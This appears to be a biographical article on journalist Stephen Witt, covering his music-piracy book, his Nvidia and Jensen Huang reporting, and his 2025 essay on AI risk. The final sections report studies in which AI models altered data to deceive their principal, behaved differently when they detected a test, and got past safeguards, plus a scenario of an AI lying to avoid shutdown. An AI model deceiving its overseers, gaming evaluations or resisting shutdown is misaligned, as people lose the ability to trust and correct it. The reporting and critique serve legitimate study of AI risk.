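# Stephen Witt: from hedge funds to reporting on Nvidia and AI

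## Hedge funds, journalism school and How Music Got Free

Stephen Witt (born 1979) is an American journalist who writes about technology and the businesses built around it. He worked at hedge funds before he became a writer, and is best known for *How Music Got Free* (2015), a history of music piracy, and *The Thinking Machine* (2025), a biography of Jensen Huang. Huang co-founded Nvidia in 1993 and had been its only chief executive when the biography came out. The American company designs most of the chips used to train and run AI systems. Its main product is the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that does many simple calculations at once. Engineers built GPUs for video games, which repeat roughly the same arithmetic to colour millions of dots many times a second. Neural networks, the kind of software behind modern AI, also need huge quantities of simple arithmetic, so the same chips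 suit them. Witt recounted on the Modern CTO podcast episode *How Jensen Huang Built the World's Most Valuable Company* that researchers trained AlexNet, the network that set off the current era of AI, on two $500 gaming cards they had bought online.

### Mathematics, finance and East Africa

Witt comes from New Hampshire but grew up in Minnesota. He expected to be a computer scientist and took an internship at Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre near Chicago. He applied to its AI group, which was trying to build intelligence out of formal logic, but didn't get in. The laboratory instead put him on a team working on automatic differentiation, a method for computing how much a program's output changes when each of its inputs changes. This seemed to him so far from AI that he gave up on the field. He told Modern CTO that he had it "completely backwards", because the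 attempt to build AI from logic failed, while automatic differentiation underlies backpropagation, the procedure used to train neural networks.

Witt graduated from the University of Chicago in 2001 with a degree in mathematics, then spent about six years at hedge funds, private investment firms for wealthy and institutional clients, first in Chicago and then in New York. The publisher's biography, MUP's *Stephen Richard Witt*, gives these details but does not name the funds or describe his work. Witt kept a shareholder's mindset from those years and applies it to journalism, he told the Fortune editor Lichtenberg (2025) in *The rocket ship keeps going off*. When they discussed whether AI was a financial bubble, he talked about the timing of cash flows.

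Witt moved to New York in 2005. In 2008 he left for East Africa to work in economic development, where he grew disillusioned with the work and started a blog about his dissatisfaction with expatriate life. His father was a journalist, and Witt had long thought about writing himself. People liked the blog, and it made him consider writing something book-length. In 2010, at 31, he enrolled at Columbia University's Graduate School of Journalism, and he graduated the following year. *How a Columbia J-School Student Tracked Down the 'Patient Zero'*, in The Village Voice, gives the fullest account of these years.

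### A book made from coursework

Witt found his subject in his own collection of pirated music. He arrived at college in 1997 with a two-gigabyte computer and filled it with pirated songs in his first semester. By graduation he had six full drives, and by 2005 he had nearly 15,000 albums' worth of music. Estimates of the number of songs range from about 100,000 to more than 150,000, far more than anyone could listen to. "I was hoarding music to impress my nerdy friends," he said in The Edge Markets' *How streaming changed the music industry*. Browsing the list one day, he realised that he had no idea where any of it had come from. Some of the albums had appeared online before they reached the shops, so other students were unlikely to be the only source.

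At Columbia he pursued this question in his coursework. For a class on profile writing, he paid his own way to Germany over Thanksgiving to interview Karlheinz Brandenburg, the engineer who led the invention of the MP3. For an investigative reporting class, he wrote about a factory worker named Dell Glover. For a class on book proposals, he wrote the proposal for *How Music Got Free*.

Witt initially tried to identify the first person to pirate an MP3, but failed. He then pulled about a hundred piracy prosecutions from PACER, the paid database of US federal court records, picking names out of FBI press releases. Witt told Vice that one of these defendants, Glover, had leaked more than the other 99 put together. According to Christie (2017), in *Tracking down the one person who nearly ruined the music industry*, Witt had only a name, a rough description and a location, so he searched Facebook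 and messaged someone who seemed to fit, and Glover telephoned within a day. No journalist had contacted Glover before.

Witt and Glover talked by phone, and Witt turned the calls into a master's thesis of about 5,000 words. Glover asked to read it. Witt was afraid to email it to a man famous for leaking things, so he printed it, drove to North Carolina, where they met for the first time, and read it aloud on the sofa. Glover told him it was a great story but that there was a lot Witt didn't know, and began telling him what he had held back, including a sideline in bootleg DVDs. Winning Glover's trust took more than three years. When Witt finally asked why he had never told anyone, Glover answered, "Man, no one ever asked." The exchange closes the book's introduction, which the Chicago broadcaster WTTW published.

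Witt supplemented his interviews with internal FBI memoranda, obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, and with records from the pirates, who he told the California broadcaster KQED "kept very good records". He had not published a single news article when he sold the book, and an excerpt from it to The New Yorker. The excerpt, *The Man Who Broke the Music Business* (Witt, 2015), told Glover's story and appeared in April 2015. Viking published the book that June.

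### How the MP3 works

*How Music Got Free* moves between three main figures: Brandenburg, the record executive Doug Morris, and Glover. Brandenburg comes first because without compression nobody would have bothered to send music over a telephone line.

A compact disc stores sound as 44,100 measurements a second for each of two stereo channels. Each measurement takes 16 bits, so a second of music takes about 1,411,000 bits. Brandenburg worked at the Fraunhofer Society, a German research organisation with state funding. According to Prospect's *How Music Got Free by Stephen Witt*, he started from the finding that the ear takes in only a small part of the sound that reaches it, and his team aimed to compress each second of sound into 128,000 bits.

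At the CD rate of 1,411,000 bits a second, a four-minute song takes up about 339 million bits, or roughly 42 megabytes. As an MP3 at 128,000 bits a second, it takes up about 31 million bits, or a little under 4 megabytes, which is one eleventh of the size. A home modem of the late 1990s carried at most 56,000 bits a second, so the CD version would have taken an hour and forty minutes to download and the MP3 about nine minutes.

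The encoder saves space in two ways. It uses few or no bits for sounds the listener can't pick out, such as a quiet note drowned out by a loud one close to it in pitch, which permanently discards information. It then applies Huffman coding, a lossless method that gives short codes to common values and long codes to rare ones. To check what they could discard, the engineers spent long nights listening on headphones to Suzanne Vega's unaccompanied song "Tom's Diner", as Derek Walmsley recounts in the London Review of Books' *How Music Got Free*.

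The MP3 worked, but hardly anyone wanted it, and a rival format, MP2, won the contest for industry support. At a trade fair in Paris in February 1995, Brandenburg's team sat at a small desk in a corner while delegates walked past, and a Philips executive told them that there would never be a commercial MP3 player. The musician Bob Stanley (2015) retells the scene in his review *Music is free now*. Brandenburg put the encoder online for anyone to download. Pirates picked it up, and by September 1996 one of them was calling the MP3 their secret weapon in an underground newsletter. Within a few years Fraunhofer was earning more than $100 million a year from licences. The engineers claim to oppose piracy, but it made their fortune, and Witt called them hypocrites in an interview for Reason, *Stealing Music Was the Late '90s Version of Drug Experimentation*.

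A decade later, Witt told Lichtenberg that Nvidia's early work on AI chips had followed the same course as the Fraunhofer engineers' work, with years of development before there were customers. He argued that markets are bad at supporting technologies that take so long to pay off. A state-funded institute supported the Fraunhofer engineers, and Nvidia had Huang, who put up with a stagnant share price for ten years.

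### The executive and the factory worker

Doug Morris ran Universal Music Group, the largest record company, from 1995 to 2011, and later ran Sony's music business. The 1990s were the industry's most profitable years yet, with labels charging $16.98 for a disc that cost less than a dollar to make, and its leaders saw little reason to change. When Brandenburg went to the Recording Industry Association of America in 1997 to propose an MP3 that would resist copying, he learned that the industry did not "believe" in selling music electronically, according to Gill's *How Music Got Free by Stephen Witt, book review* (2015). The industry later sued Napster, a service that let users copy songs from one another's computers, and won. It also sued Diamond, a maker of portable MP3 players, and lost. In Witt's phrase, it had "won the wrong lawsuit", because people already had the songs on their hard drives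 and Apple was now free to sell them the iPod. strategy+business' *My Tunes* (2016) reports that US revenue from recorded music fell from $14.6 billion in 2000 to less than $7 billion in 2014.

Witt judges Morris more kindly than most do. He thinks Morris did better than any competitor could have in an impossible position, and he credits him for Vevo, which turned music videos from free advertising into a source of income.

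Glover worked at the PolyGram plant in Kings Mountain, North Carolina, which Universal took over when it bought PolyGram. The merger made Morris more powerful and brought more of the biggest releases through Glover's plant. Guards checked departing workers with metal-detecting wands. Large belt buckles were fashionable locally and always set off the wands, but nobody had to remove them, so workers hid discs in latex gloves behind their buckles. Glover copied the music and passed it to Kali, the pseudonymous leader of an online group called Rabid Neurosis, or RNS. He took no payment for the albums, but in return he got access to the group's private servers, which were full of films and games that he burned to disc and sold around town.

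RNS put out about 20,000 albums between 1996 and 2007, and almost 2,000 of them came from Glover. The FBI caught him in 2007. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit copyright infringement and served three months in prison. A jury acquitted the man prosecutors accused of being Kali.

### How far the argument holds

Witt came to believe that the great majority of pirated MP3s started with a few organised groups, and that one could often trace a file to a particular time and person. He had first assumed, like most people, that strangers all over the world had uploaded the songs piecemeal. He had good evidence for his later view from court files with wiretap transcripts, a database of leaks going back to 1982, and traces in the MP3s themselves.

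Witt's claim about Glover alone is weaker. In the introduction, he writes that "perhaps even a majority" of the files he had pirated originated with Glover. But Witt owned nearly 15,000 albums' worth of music, and Glover leaked almost 2,000 albums. Even if Witt had downloaded every album Glover leaked, they would have made up about 13 percent of his collection.

Rocknerd's *Stephen Witt* (2016), a blog review, accepts Witt's account of where the files came from but doubts that the leakers did much to bring the industry down. The reviewer, who followed these events closely at the time, attributes the collapse to computers, the internet, ever larger hard disks and some form of compression, and argues that the MP2 would have served if the MP3 had failed. In the reviewer's view, free music mattered far more than the early arrival of some big rap albums.

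It seems right about Glover at least. RNS also had members known as Tuesday rippers, who bought CDs on the day of release and put them online, so without him most of the same albums would have turned up a few weeks later. Getting albums weeks earlier did have some effect, and Eminem rescheduled a tour when *The Eminem Show* leaked almost a month early, but it can't explain why sales halved.

Witt might not mind the objection much. He had planned to survey piracy in every medium but dropped the idea because it had no narrative drive. He told Vice that his real goal was to write a book people would finish.

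### Prizes and reviews

Penguin Random House's page for *How Music Got Free* lists the book as shortlisted for the Financial Times and McKinsey business book award, the J. Anthony Lukas Book Prize and the Los Angeles Times Book Prize. It later became a television documentary series. In The Washington Post's *Stephen Witt's 'How Music Got Free' explains just that* (2015), Louis Bayard called it "whip-smart" and "superbly reported". Stanley liked how concise and funny it was on technical matters that could easily have bogged it down. Pirates posted the book online about 16 hours before its official release, which thrilled Witt, though he suspected it did not thrill his publisher.

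Several critics noticed how little music there was in the book. Gill found the story engrossing but thought it spent too long on Morris's career, and found it sadly ironic that the year's most important music book was about business and technology. Prospect's reviewer wanted to know how MP3s had changed listening, and missed the thousands of blogs where enthusiasts posted rare records with explanatory essays.

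The music critic Carl Wilson wrote the harshest review, in Bookforum. He granted that no book he knew gave a more detailed picture of how music distribution had reached its current state. But Witt almost never quotes the people he interviewed. He retells their accounts as if he had been in the room, and Wilson often wanted to ask, "According to whom?" The complaint is fair, because the book's best scenes involve people alone at their computers, though court records independently support some of the book. Wilson also saw "class contempt" in the treatment of the young pirates, and thought Witt had absorbed too much of Morris's point of view to ask whether large record companies were the best way to get musicians paid.

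Witt's sympathy for Morris was deliberate. He told Vice that he left musicians out because they always get their say. Everyone hated record executives, he said, and he had become more interested in their point of view.

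## Magazine features, television and the 2023 Nvidia profile

*How Music Got Free* gave Witt the chance to write for magazines. He wrote for The New Yorker for a while and then found that he couldn't write. He told Modern CTO that the block lasted about five years, during which he "produced almost nothing". People seemed to like his articles, but he was too ashamed of them to look at them. The shame never went away, but he eventually decided that it didn't matter and went back to work. Penguin Random House lists The New Yorker, the Financial Times, New York, The Wall Street Journal, Rolling Stone and GQ among the publications that have run his writing.

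### A rapper and a drone

In January 2019 Rolling Stone published Witt's *The Rise and Fall of a Hip-Hop Supervillain*, a profile of Tekashi 6ix9ine, a rapper from Brooklyn whose real name is Daniel Hernandez. Federal prosecutors had charged Hernandez with racketeering two months earlier.

Witt interviewed Hernandez and many of the people who worked with him, and Complex (2019) called the result the most detailed profile of the rapper to date. Hernandez had a minimum-wage job and no particular wish to be a musician. He needed money quickly and was good at social media, so he used it to become a rapper. Elliott Grainge, the head of his label, told Witt that about 80 percent of the comments about him were hateful, but that the label's data showed the same people went to his shows and bought the T-shirts. After Hernandez was kidnapped, Grainge tried to persuade him to move from New York to a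 Los Angeles suburb, but Hernandez didn't like the idea.

Witt's sources gave different impressions of how hard Hernandez worked on his music. Grainge said that Hernandez had been to the recording studio perhaps 15 times, never for much more than an hour, and had 15 hits. Andrew Green, who co-wrote several of the songs, said that he and Hernandez had spent almost four months on the breakthrough hit "Gummo", trying one rhythm after another. Both accounts could be true, since a song can take months to write and an hour to record. But readers would have been misled if they had heard only from Grainge, or only from Hernandez, who liked to boast of making no effort.

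Witt's next confirmed feature, published in The New Yorker in May 2022, was about the Bayraktar TB2, an armed Turkish drone that Ukraine was then using against the Russian army. He described how precise and lethal the drone was, and what it had done for Turkey's standing among its neighbours. Selçuk Bayraktar, the engineer who designed it, had helped turn Turkey into a drone power, which neither Turkey nor its rivals had foreseen. With this article Witt moved from music to hardware, though not yet to AI, before ChatGPT came out. His book on the MP3 had also covered engineers whose invention became unexpectedly important, and he would return to that subject with Nvidia.

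### Two documentary series

Showtime (2020) credited the Rolling Stone article as the inspiration for its three-part television documentary, *Supervillain: The Making of Tekashi 6ix9ine*, and named Witt as one of eight executive producers. Karam Gill directed the series, which came out in 2021. When Witt's article appeared, Hernandez seemed likely to spend years in prison, but he was out by the spring of 2020 and gave the filmmakers an interview.

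*How Music Got Free*, a two-part television series based on Witt's first book, began streaming in June 2024, according to Paramount+ (2024). Alexandria Stapleton directed it, and The Music Universe's *Paramount+ announces 'How Music Got Free' docuseries* lists Witt among the executive producers. Eminem, who once had to reschedule a tour because of a leak, was also an executive producer. Witt appears on screen as well, according to The Brag.

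Stapleton was much warmer towards the pirates than the book. Carl Wilson had accused Witt of class contempt for them, but Stapleton presented them as innovators. She told Farber (2024), in *From stealing to Spotify*, that they "wound up creating the world we now live in". She compared Glover's subscription service, which told his circle which albums and films were coming, to Netflix. On camera, he and other workers from the plant talked about stealing the discs, mostly without regret. They stole partly out of resentment, because they earned low hourly wages making products that brought the company millions. By 2024 Glover was chief maintenance technician at a truck plant in his home town.

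Witt blamed the industry's collapse on Apple's decision to sell songs one at a time, which he told Farber "did more damage to the industry than anything". A fan who wanted one song used to have to buy a $15 CD, but could now buy the song for a dollar. His account is hard to reconcile with the idea that leakers nearly ruined the business. It also can't be the whole explanation, since American sales were already falling when Apple opened its music store in 2003.

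### Tim Berners-Lee's memoir

Witt also ghostwrote *This Is for Everyone*, the memoir of Tim Berners-Lee, inventor of the World Wide Web, which Macmillan published in September 2025. Bellamy (2026), in *Book review*, describes the memoir as "written with journalist Stephen Witt", but Publishers Weekly's *This Is for Everyone* lists Berners-Lee alone as the author and calls the book a "knotty memoir-cum-manifesto".

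Reviewers disagreed about the prose. Bellamy, who had grown up alongside the web, compared reading the book to walking beside someone who had helped to shape that world. John Arlidge of The Times called the prose "writing so bad it would shame ChatGPT". Good Reading's *This Is For Everyone by Tim Berners-Lee* (2025) gave the book four stars out of five, but did not find the prose "particularly engaging or lively".

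Reviewers also disagreed about Berners-Lee's hopes for the web. Arlidge thought blind optimism was the book's worst fault, while Naomi Alderman, in The Observer, praised its "very sharp thinking about what we need to do now". Shears (2025), in *Tim Berners-Lee*, thought the memoir revealed less about the man than about his vision for the web's future. In a passage from The New York Review of Books quoted by the online bookshop Tertulia, James Gleick wrote that Berners-Lee "remains an optimist by nature" even though the web has moved far from his early hopes.

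*This Review is for Everyone* recommends the memoir but cites one mistake as a sign of poor fact-checking. The reviewer worked with Berners-Lee in 1980, and the memoir describes him as having blond hair, though it was brown at the time.

Witt is more responsible for the flat prose than for the optimism, which is Berners-Lee's own. The flatness is surprising from a writer whom critics had praised for being funny about data compression, but a ghostwriter has to sound like someone else, and here that meant giving up the voice those critics had liked.

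### How Witt got to Huang

Witt had one early hint that he was wrong about AI. In the mid-2000s, a friend who wanted to play backgammon professionally was using Snowie, a program that ran on a neural network. This shocked Witt, because he remembered neural networks from his student days as a dead technology. He didn't follow it up. He told Modern CTO that, like everyone else, he only paid attention when he saw ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022.

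Witt's first reaction was that the program wrote better than he did and that he would never find work again. He started writing about AI "as a hedge against that". Then he wanted to know what had made such a program possible. The answer was partly software, including decades of research on neural networks, and partly Nvidia's chips. Huang also seemed to him a good subject for a profile, because earlier articles had either flattered Huang or been hatchet jobs.

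Witt got his access by bluffing. He told The New Yorker that Huang had agreed to a profile, and he told Huang that The New Yorker wanted one. Neither statement was true, but both agreed. He had learned the trick from a video that taught entrepreneurs how to land a sale. The story comes from Witt, who tells it for laughs and may have embellished it. If it's accurate, he misled both his editors and Huang. Nobody seems to have been worse off, since each got what Witt had promised, but he risked losing the trust of both, which a reporter depends on.

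Witt had one hour with Huang, and he did three or four times his usual research for it. He read every New York Times article that had mentioned Nvidia since the company went public, about 700 of them. He watched every video of Huang he could find, including some from the early days of YouTube, and listed every question a journalist had asked him. Then he wrote questions that did not overlap with any on the list.

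In a 2009 episode of the Taiwanese programme *Boss Talk*, conducted half in Chinese and half in English, Huang had mentioned nearly dying in a car accident, and the interviewer had moved on. Witt opened his interview by asking about the accident. Huang perked up and asked how he had heard of it. Witt later learned that Huang expects the same preparation from Nvidia's executives and calls his own homework a superpower. The hour-long interview led to a second, and eventually to six interviews and conversations with Huang's friends and colleagues.

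Witt had wanted to follow Huang silently for a working day, but Nvidia wouldn't allow it, so he had to rely largely on what people told him about how Huang runs the company.

### The profile's account of the AI boom

The New Yorker published the profile in its December 4, 2023, issue as "The Chosen Chip" and online as "How Jensen Huang's Nvidia Is Powering the A.I. Revolution". Witt's main claim was that Nvidia owed its position to a bet on AI that Huang had made about ten years earlier, when hardly anyone was buying chips for AI.

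Nvidia introduced its first GPU in 1999. After researchers found that the chips suited neural networks, the company began to build supercomputers around them. Systems such as ChatGPT train and run on such computers. AI companies have to buy the hardware before they can compete, whether or not they end up beating their rivals. A Wall Street analyst told Witt that there was a war going on in AI and that Nvidia was "the only arms dealer".

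In WKMS's *How Nvidia dominated the AI chip market*, a 2024 radio interview, Witt recalled that he had compared Huang to the farmer in the film *Field of Dreams*, who builds a baseball field in his corn and trusts that players will come. The comparison fits Huang's early decision to spend years making gaming cards usable for scientific computing without knowing which science would need them. His decision to turn the company towards AI was different, because he made it only after researchers had shown what neural networks could do on Nvidia's cards. Witt drew this distinction himself in WNYC Studios' *Why the Tech Giant Nvidia May Own the Future*, in April 2025, where he said that AI's success on its hardware "came as a surprise" to Nvidia. Huang deserves credit for paying for the research and acting quickly on the results, but he did not foresee the AI boom from the start.

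Witt asked Huang whether he was making any bet of that size now. Huang answered "Omniverse", Nvidia's system for building virtual worlds for industry. Witt tried similar products and watched a detailed 3D scene appear when he spoke a command. In the profile he described a ramen shop with light on the counters and steam rising from the pot. He told the radio audience he had felt as if he were in the early part of Genesis, speaking things into existence.

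### The microwave oven

Witt also asked about catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that AI causes mass death or human extinction because people misuse it or because it acts against human intentions. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had left Google in 2023 to warn people about this risk. In the profile, Huang dismissed such fears by comparing AI to a microwave oven.

This was Huang's view in 2023, but the comparison was poor. Engineers design a microwave oven to do one thing, and they know what each part is for. A neural network learns its behavior from data, and its developers have to test it to find out what it will do. Huang may only have meant that a machine has no wishes of its own, but that wouldn't answer the worry about misuse, since people can use the machine to carry out theirs.

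The answer also seems inconsistent with how Huang talked about AI's benefits, when he compared it to electricity or a new industrial revolution. A technology that changes the world that much surely needs more thought than a kitchen appliance. Witt seems to have found the answer unsatisfying as well. He told WNYC Studios that he asked Huang the question in every interview because he thought it was so important, and that Huang was always dismissive.

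### On the radio

Within months of the profile, Witt was explaining Nvidia on American public radio. He gave the WKMS interview in March 2024 from Nvidia's AI conference in San Jose, which drew about 16,000 people. By then Nvidia was worth more than Amazon or Google's parent company. Witt put its lead over competitors such as Intel at "maybe five or 10 years" and called its position a virtual monopoly. Asked about the CHIPS Act, which set aside more than $50 billion for American chip manufacturing, he said Nvidia would benefit only as a customer of the new factories because it doesn't make its own chips. He expected the factories to be built, but warned that other countries were building them too and that there might be a glut.

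Witt appeared again in June, days after Nvidia passed Microsoft to become the world's most valuable company. In South Carolina Public Radio's *What does Nvidia's meteoric rise indicate about AI's potential?*, he described Huang as funny and charismatic but hard to work for, like a general or a very intense basketball coach. He mistakenly said that Nvidia went public in 2001; it did so in 1999.

The interviewer, Ailsa Chang, asked whether AI was a bubble. Witt said it was nothing like the dot-com years, citing academic computer scientists who had no money at stake and thought the technology revolutionary. "It's not hype," he said. But he left open whether the profits would go to Nvidia in the long run. His caution was sensible, because computer scientists can judge whether a technology works, but their opinion is little help in valuing Nvidia's shares.

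By then Witt had far more material on Huang than would fit in a magazine article. *Raking in the Chips*, in the Claremont Review of Books, notes that his next book, *The Thinking Machine*, grew out of the profile.

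## The Thinking Machine and the 2025 essays on AI

Viking published *The Thinking Machine* in April 2025. Witt told Modern CTO that he had set out to write a company history but "inadvertently ended up writing a biography" because Huang had run Nvidia from the start. He had eight or nine months to write it, compared with five years for *How Music Got Free*. He worked from nine in the morning until nine at night, seven days a week, and then had to take four months off.

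Witt's bluff got him only the magazine profile and a first hour with Huang, and his preparation earned him the rest. The podcast's producers overstated the bluff when they advertised the podcast interview by saying Witt had "lied his way into six interviews" with Huang.

He also talked to Huang's executives, employees and friends, including one from sixth grade, and to the architect of Nvidia's headquarters. Morris Chang, the founder of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, dismissed the question of what made Huang different and said Huang was just smarter than everyone else. Witt told WNYC Studios that he did "a couple of hundred hours of interviews", and that perhaps 1 percent of such research ends up in a book.

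Witt tried writing some of the book with AI. He gave a program five or six paragraphs of his prose and asked for the next one, but the change of voice was obvious and he gave up. AI was much better at explaining things. He would ask it to describe how a chip's clock cycle works as if he were 12 years old, and he found he could barely improve on its answers, though he says he didn't copy them.

Witt worried that readers would find microchips boring. He read his drafts aloud, listening for the point where someone might put the book down, and ended every chapter on a cliffhanger. The method suited the audiobook, which he narrated himself and which brought in about 60 percent of his sales.

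### From games to neural networks

On the economics podcast EconTalk (2026), Witt divides Nvidia's rise into three phases. In the first, Nvidia made chips for 3D video games, competed with 30 or 40 other companies and nearly went bankrupt twice. Huang rescued it by testing a chip in a simulator instead of building a prototype, which saved about six months, and then hired away his rivals' best engineers. The second phase began around 2001, when scientists noticed how much arithmetic the chips could do. In an ordinary processor, about 3 percent of the silicon is active at each tick of the clock, but in Nvidia's chips it was 30 or 40 percent. Physicists and medical researchers were hacking the graphics software to use this power, so Huang gave them CUDA, a free platform for general computing on a GPU. Scientists who wrote their programs for CUDA had to keep buying Nvidia's hardware. The project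 cost more than a billion dollars a year, and investors disliked it.

The third phase began in 2012 with AlexNet, a neural network that Alex Krizhevsky of the University of Toronto trained in his bedroom. It recognised images far better than earlier programs. Hardly anyone believed in neural networks then, and a standard AI textbook of the time gave them about 16 of its 1,100 pages. This neglect helped Nvidia, because researchers had little old code to rewrite and could build the new field on CUDA from scratch. In 2013 Nvidia's software team opposed making tools for neural networks, but Huang overruled them and made AI the company's top priority. In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT. Transformers improve with more data and computing power, and Witt estimates that they multiplied demand for Nvidia's chips by a hundred or even a thousand.

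Witt mostly rejects the idea that Huang was lucky, because Huang was deliberately trying to start a scientific revolution on his own hardware. Witt is more sceptical of how Huang tells the story. Huang likes to say that there was no market for 3D game chips when he founded Nvidia, but Witt points out that dozens of companies were chasing it. Witt told EconTalk that the details of Huang's anecdotes "tend to shift around a bit over time".

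### The last interview

In their final interview for the book, Witt played Huang a 1964 clip of the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke talking about machines that might outthink people. Witt asked what the world would look like in twenty years, and whether there would be any place for people if robots did the physical work and AI did the mental work, or whether they would "just play tennis".

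Huang started shouting and said, with an expletive, that he had never read Clarke's books. According to the Claremont Review of Books, Huang told Witt that this could not be "a ridiculous sci-fi story" and said, "We are serious people, doing serious work." Witt says he wasn't trying to provoke Huang and was surprised because Clarke had been optimistic about the machines.

Witt had asked Huang about more than catastrophic risk. He told Modern CTO that he wanted an answer even if Huang expected utopia, but Huang wouldn't give him one. Witt concluded that Huang reasons forward from what exists, like an engineer, and hates to speculate. That may be a good habit in a chip designer, but it's less reassuring when his customers are trying to build machines that can do everyone's job.

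The interviews didn't calm Witt's fears. In the book he wrote that the end of his profession seemed to be approaching, then the end of reality, then the end of consciousness. A reviewer who quoted the passage on the forum LessWrong thought Huang said too little for anyone to infer his reasons, and guessed that he was mostly thinking of what was good for his business.

The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *The Man Behind the World's Most Coveted Microchip* (2025) says Huang believes there is "zero risk" in developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. This may oversimplify his view. The LessWrong reviewer found a 2023 interview in which Huang said that no AI should be able to learn without a human in the loop, a rule that would be unnecessary if there were no risk.

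Witt later described the disagreement as one between economics and biology. He told EconTalk that economists see AI as another tool for making people richer and healthier, as Huang does. But neural networks imitate the brain, and some of the field's pioneers see them as something closer to a new form of life. New forms of life have often harmed existing ones, as when algae first filled the air with oxygen and killed almost everything then alive. Witt thinks the outcome depends on whether AI systems can come to sustain themselves and want to survive.

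The comparison explains why people who agree about AI's power can disagree about its danger. But it doesn't show that AI will behave like an organism. Evolution favored creatures that fought to survive, whereas companies train AI to do what customers will pay for. The comparison also leaves out misuse.

### Reviews and a prize

*The Thinking Machine* won the 2025 Financial Times and Schroders Business Book of the Year award. *How Music Got Free* was shortlisted for the same newspaper's prize ten years earlier. According to Penguin Random House, The Economist named the new book one of the best of the year, and Katie Notopoulos called it "a lively biography" in The New York Times Book Review. Publishers Weekly's reviewer found it insightful and noted that Nvidia's employees revere Huang even though he screams at them.

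James Surowiecki, in The Atlantic, liked the book for what it reveals about people other than Huang. According to The Week's summary of his review, Nvidia depended on engineers who could change jobs freely, talented immigrants, and research paid for by universities and the federal government. This is a useful corrective to Witt's remark on Modern CTO that "Jensen is NVIDIA".

The Claremont reviewer compared the book with *The Nvidia Way*, a study of Huang's management by Tae Kim, a writer at the financial magazine Barron's. The reviewer found Kim clearer on how Huang runs the company. Employees must present ideas on a whiteboard, for example, so that they can't hide behind polished slides, and Huang criticises people in public so that everyone can learn from it. The reviewer also found Kim slightly more economical and detailed on the technology, but preferred Witt on Huang's character and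 on the problem that single-minded people like him pose for society.

The two books leave different impressions of how willing Huang is to fire people. The LessWrong reviewer took from Witt that Huang almost never fires anyone, while the Claremont reviewer took from Kim that he doesn't hesitate to, and that people who don't earn promotion have to leave. A reader who wants to know what it's like to work at Nvidia should probably read both.

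The LessWrong reviewer said the book was well written but didn't clearly explain what drives Huang. He also found that Witt was wrong to write that Huang "never offered a single political opinion", because Huang had expressed opinions on immigration and export controls. Huang then befriended Donald Trump, and Witt admitted on EconTalk that Huang had "proved me wrong" almost as soon as the book came out.

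The book became a bestseller in China, where Huang is about as famous as Steve Jobs was at his peak. Witt had tried to show Huang's good and bad sides, so he was shocked when teenagers there asked how they could be more like Huang.

### The A.I. Prompt That Could End the World

Since Huang wouldn't discuss the dangers of AI, Witt put his questions to people who test AI systems for a living. He then wrote *The A.I. Prompt That Could End the World* (Witt, 2025), a guest essay published in The New York Times on October 10. It opens with the opposing views of two of the world's most-cited scientists. Yoshua Bengio had told Witt in 2024 that he was losing sleep over the thought of an AI designing a pathogen to wipe out humanity. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, thought such talk was ridiculous. A decade of theory hadn't settled the argument, so Witt looked for data.

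Witt's first source was Leonard Tang, the 24-year-old head of Haize Labs, which looks for ways around the safeguards that stop AI systems from carrying out harmful requests. Tang's team sends a system millions of requests in forms that its developers didn't anticipate, and some get through. Witt concluded that no developer could reliably block a dangerous instruction from someone determined enough.

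Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, tests whether AI systems deceive people. In one test, an AI advised the head of a fictional company that had promised both to cut carbon emissions and to maximise profits. The AI altered the data to push its boss towards one goal between 1 and 5 percent of the time. In another test, Hobbhahn told OpenAI's GPT-5 that one goal was its only measure of success, and the rate of deception rose above 20 percent. A prerelease version, which OpenAI had trained to be helpful but not yet to be harmless and honest, deceived the testers almost 30 percent of the time.

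Hobbhahn read the systems' written reasoning and found that Anthropic's Claude sometimes worked out that it was being tested. Witt mislabels this "sycophancy", which is researchers' term for flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. They call Claude's behavior "evaluation awareness". The difference matters because an AI that behaves well only when it suspects a test will look safer than it is.

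Witt went to METR, a research group in Berkeley, for evidence of what AI can do. METR measures a system's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it completes about half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. GPT-5 almost never failed at one-minute tasks and became unpredictable at tasks of around two hours. Sydney Von Arx, a METR researcher, told Witt that GPT-5 had taken about an hour to build a small AI that identified primates by their calls, a job that would take an engineer six hours. Yet no AI had solved one particular METR math puzzle that a skilled person could do in 20 minutes.

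METR found that the time horizon was doubling about every seven months, and more recently every four. Going from two hours to a 40-hour working week takes a little over four doublings. At seven months each, that would take about 30 months from GPT-5's release in August 2025, until early 2028. At four months each, it would take about 17 months, until early 2027. Witt used the slower rate, which gave him about eight hours by October 2026 and the full working week by late 2027 or early 2028.

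These figures are already out of date. By December 2026 the best models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so progress has been at least as fast as Witt expected. His examples of what AI couldn't do are even more dated. He wrote that language models were bad at arithmetic, but AI has since solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Hobbhahn's percentages describe the models of 2025 and may not hold for later ones.

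Witt then combined these findings by imagining "some lunatic" telling an advanced AI that its only goal was to avoid being turned off. Tang's work suggested that safeguards wouldn't stop the instruction, Hobbhahn's work suggested that the AI would lie roughly 20 percent of the time, and Von Arx's work suggested that an AI able to work for weeks or months would find some way to succeed. Witt concluded that AI had passed the point that nuclear fission passed in 1939. He considered a destructive AI "a concrete possibility" and thought the only question was whether anyone would be reckless enough to build one.

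He was not hopeful about prevention. Companies were racing for what might be the biggest prize in the history of capitalism, and governments were afraid of falling behind. Chris Painter of METR suggested an international inspection agency like the one for nuclear material, but admitted this was "very far-fetched". Bengio wanted to build powerful, honest AIs to monitor the others. Bengio was sleeping better by then because he had gone back to work on the problem.

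### Does the evidence support the conclusion?

Witt's individual findings are worrying, but he draws stronger conclusions from them than they support. The 20 percent figure comes from a test with a different goal, and nobody knows whether it would hold for an AI trying to stay switched on. In METR's tests, the system often failed at tasks of a few hours, and Von Arx's success with the primate calls is little evidence that an AI could outwit everyone trying to stop it.

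Witt's evidence that AI could help create a deadly pathogen is even weaker. He wrote that the threat was "no longer a hypothetical" because Stanford scientists had used AI to design a virus, but they were experts working in a laboratory, and they designed the virus to attack E. coli bacteria. He also wrote that OpenAI seemed to agree about the threat. OpenAI had rated GPT-5's biological risk as high, but as a precaution, and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

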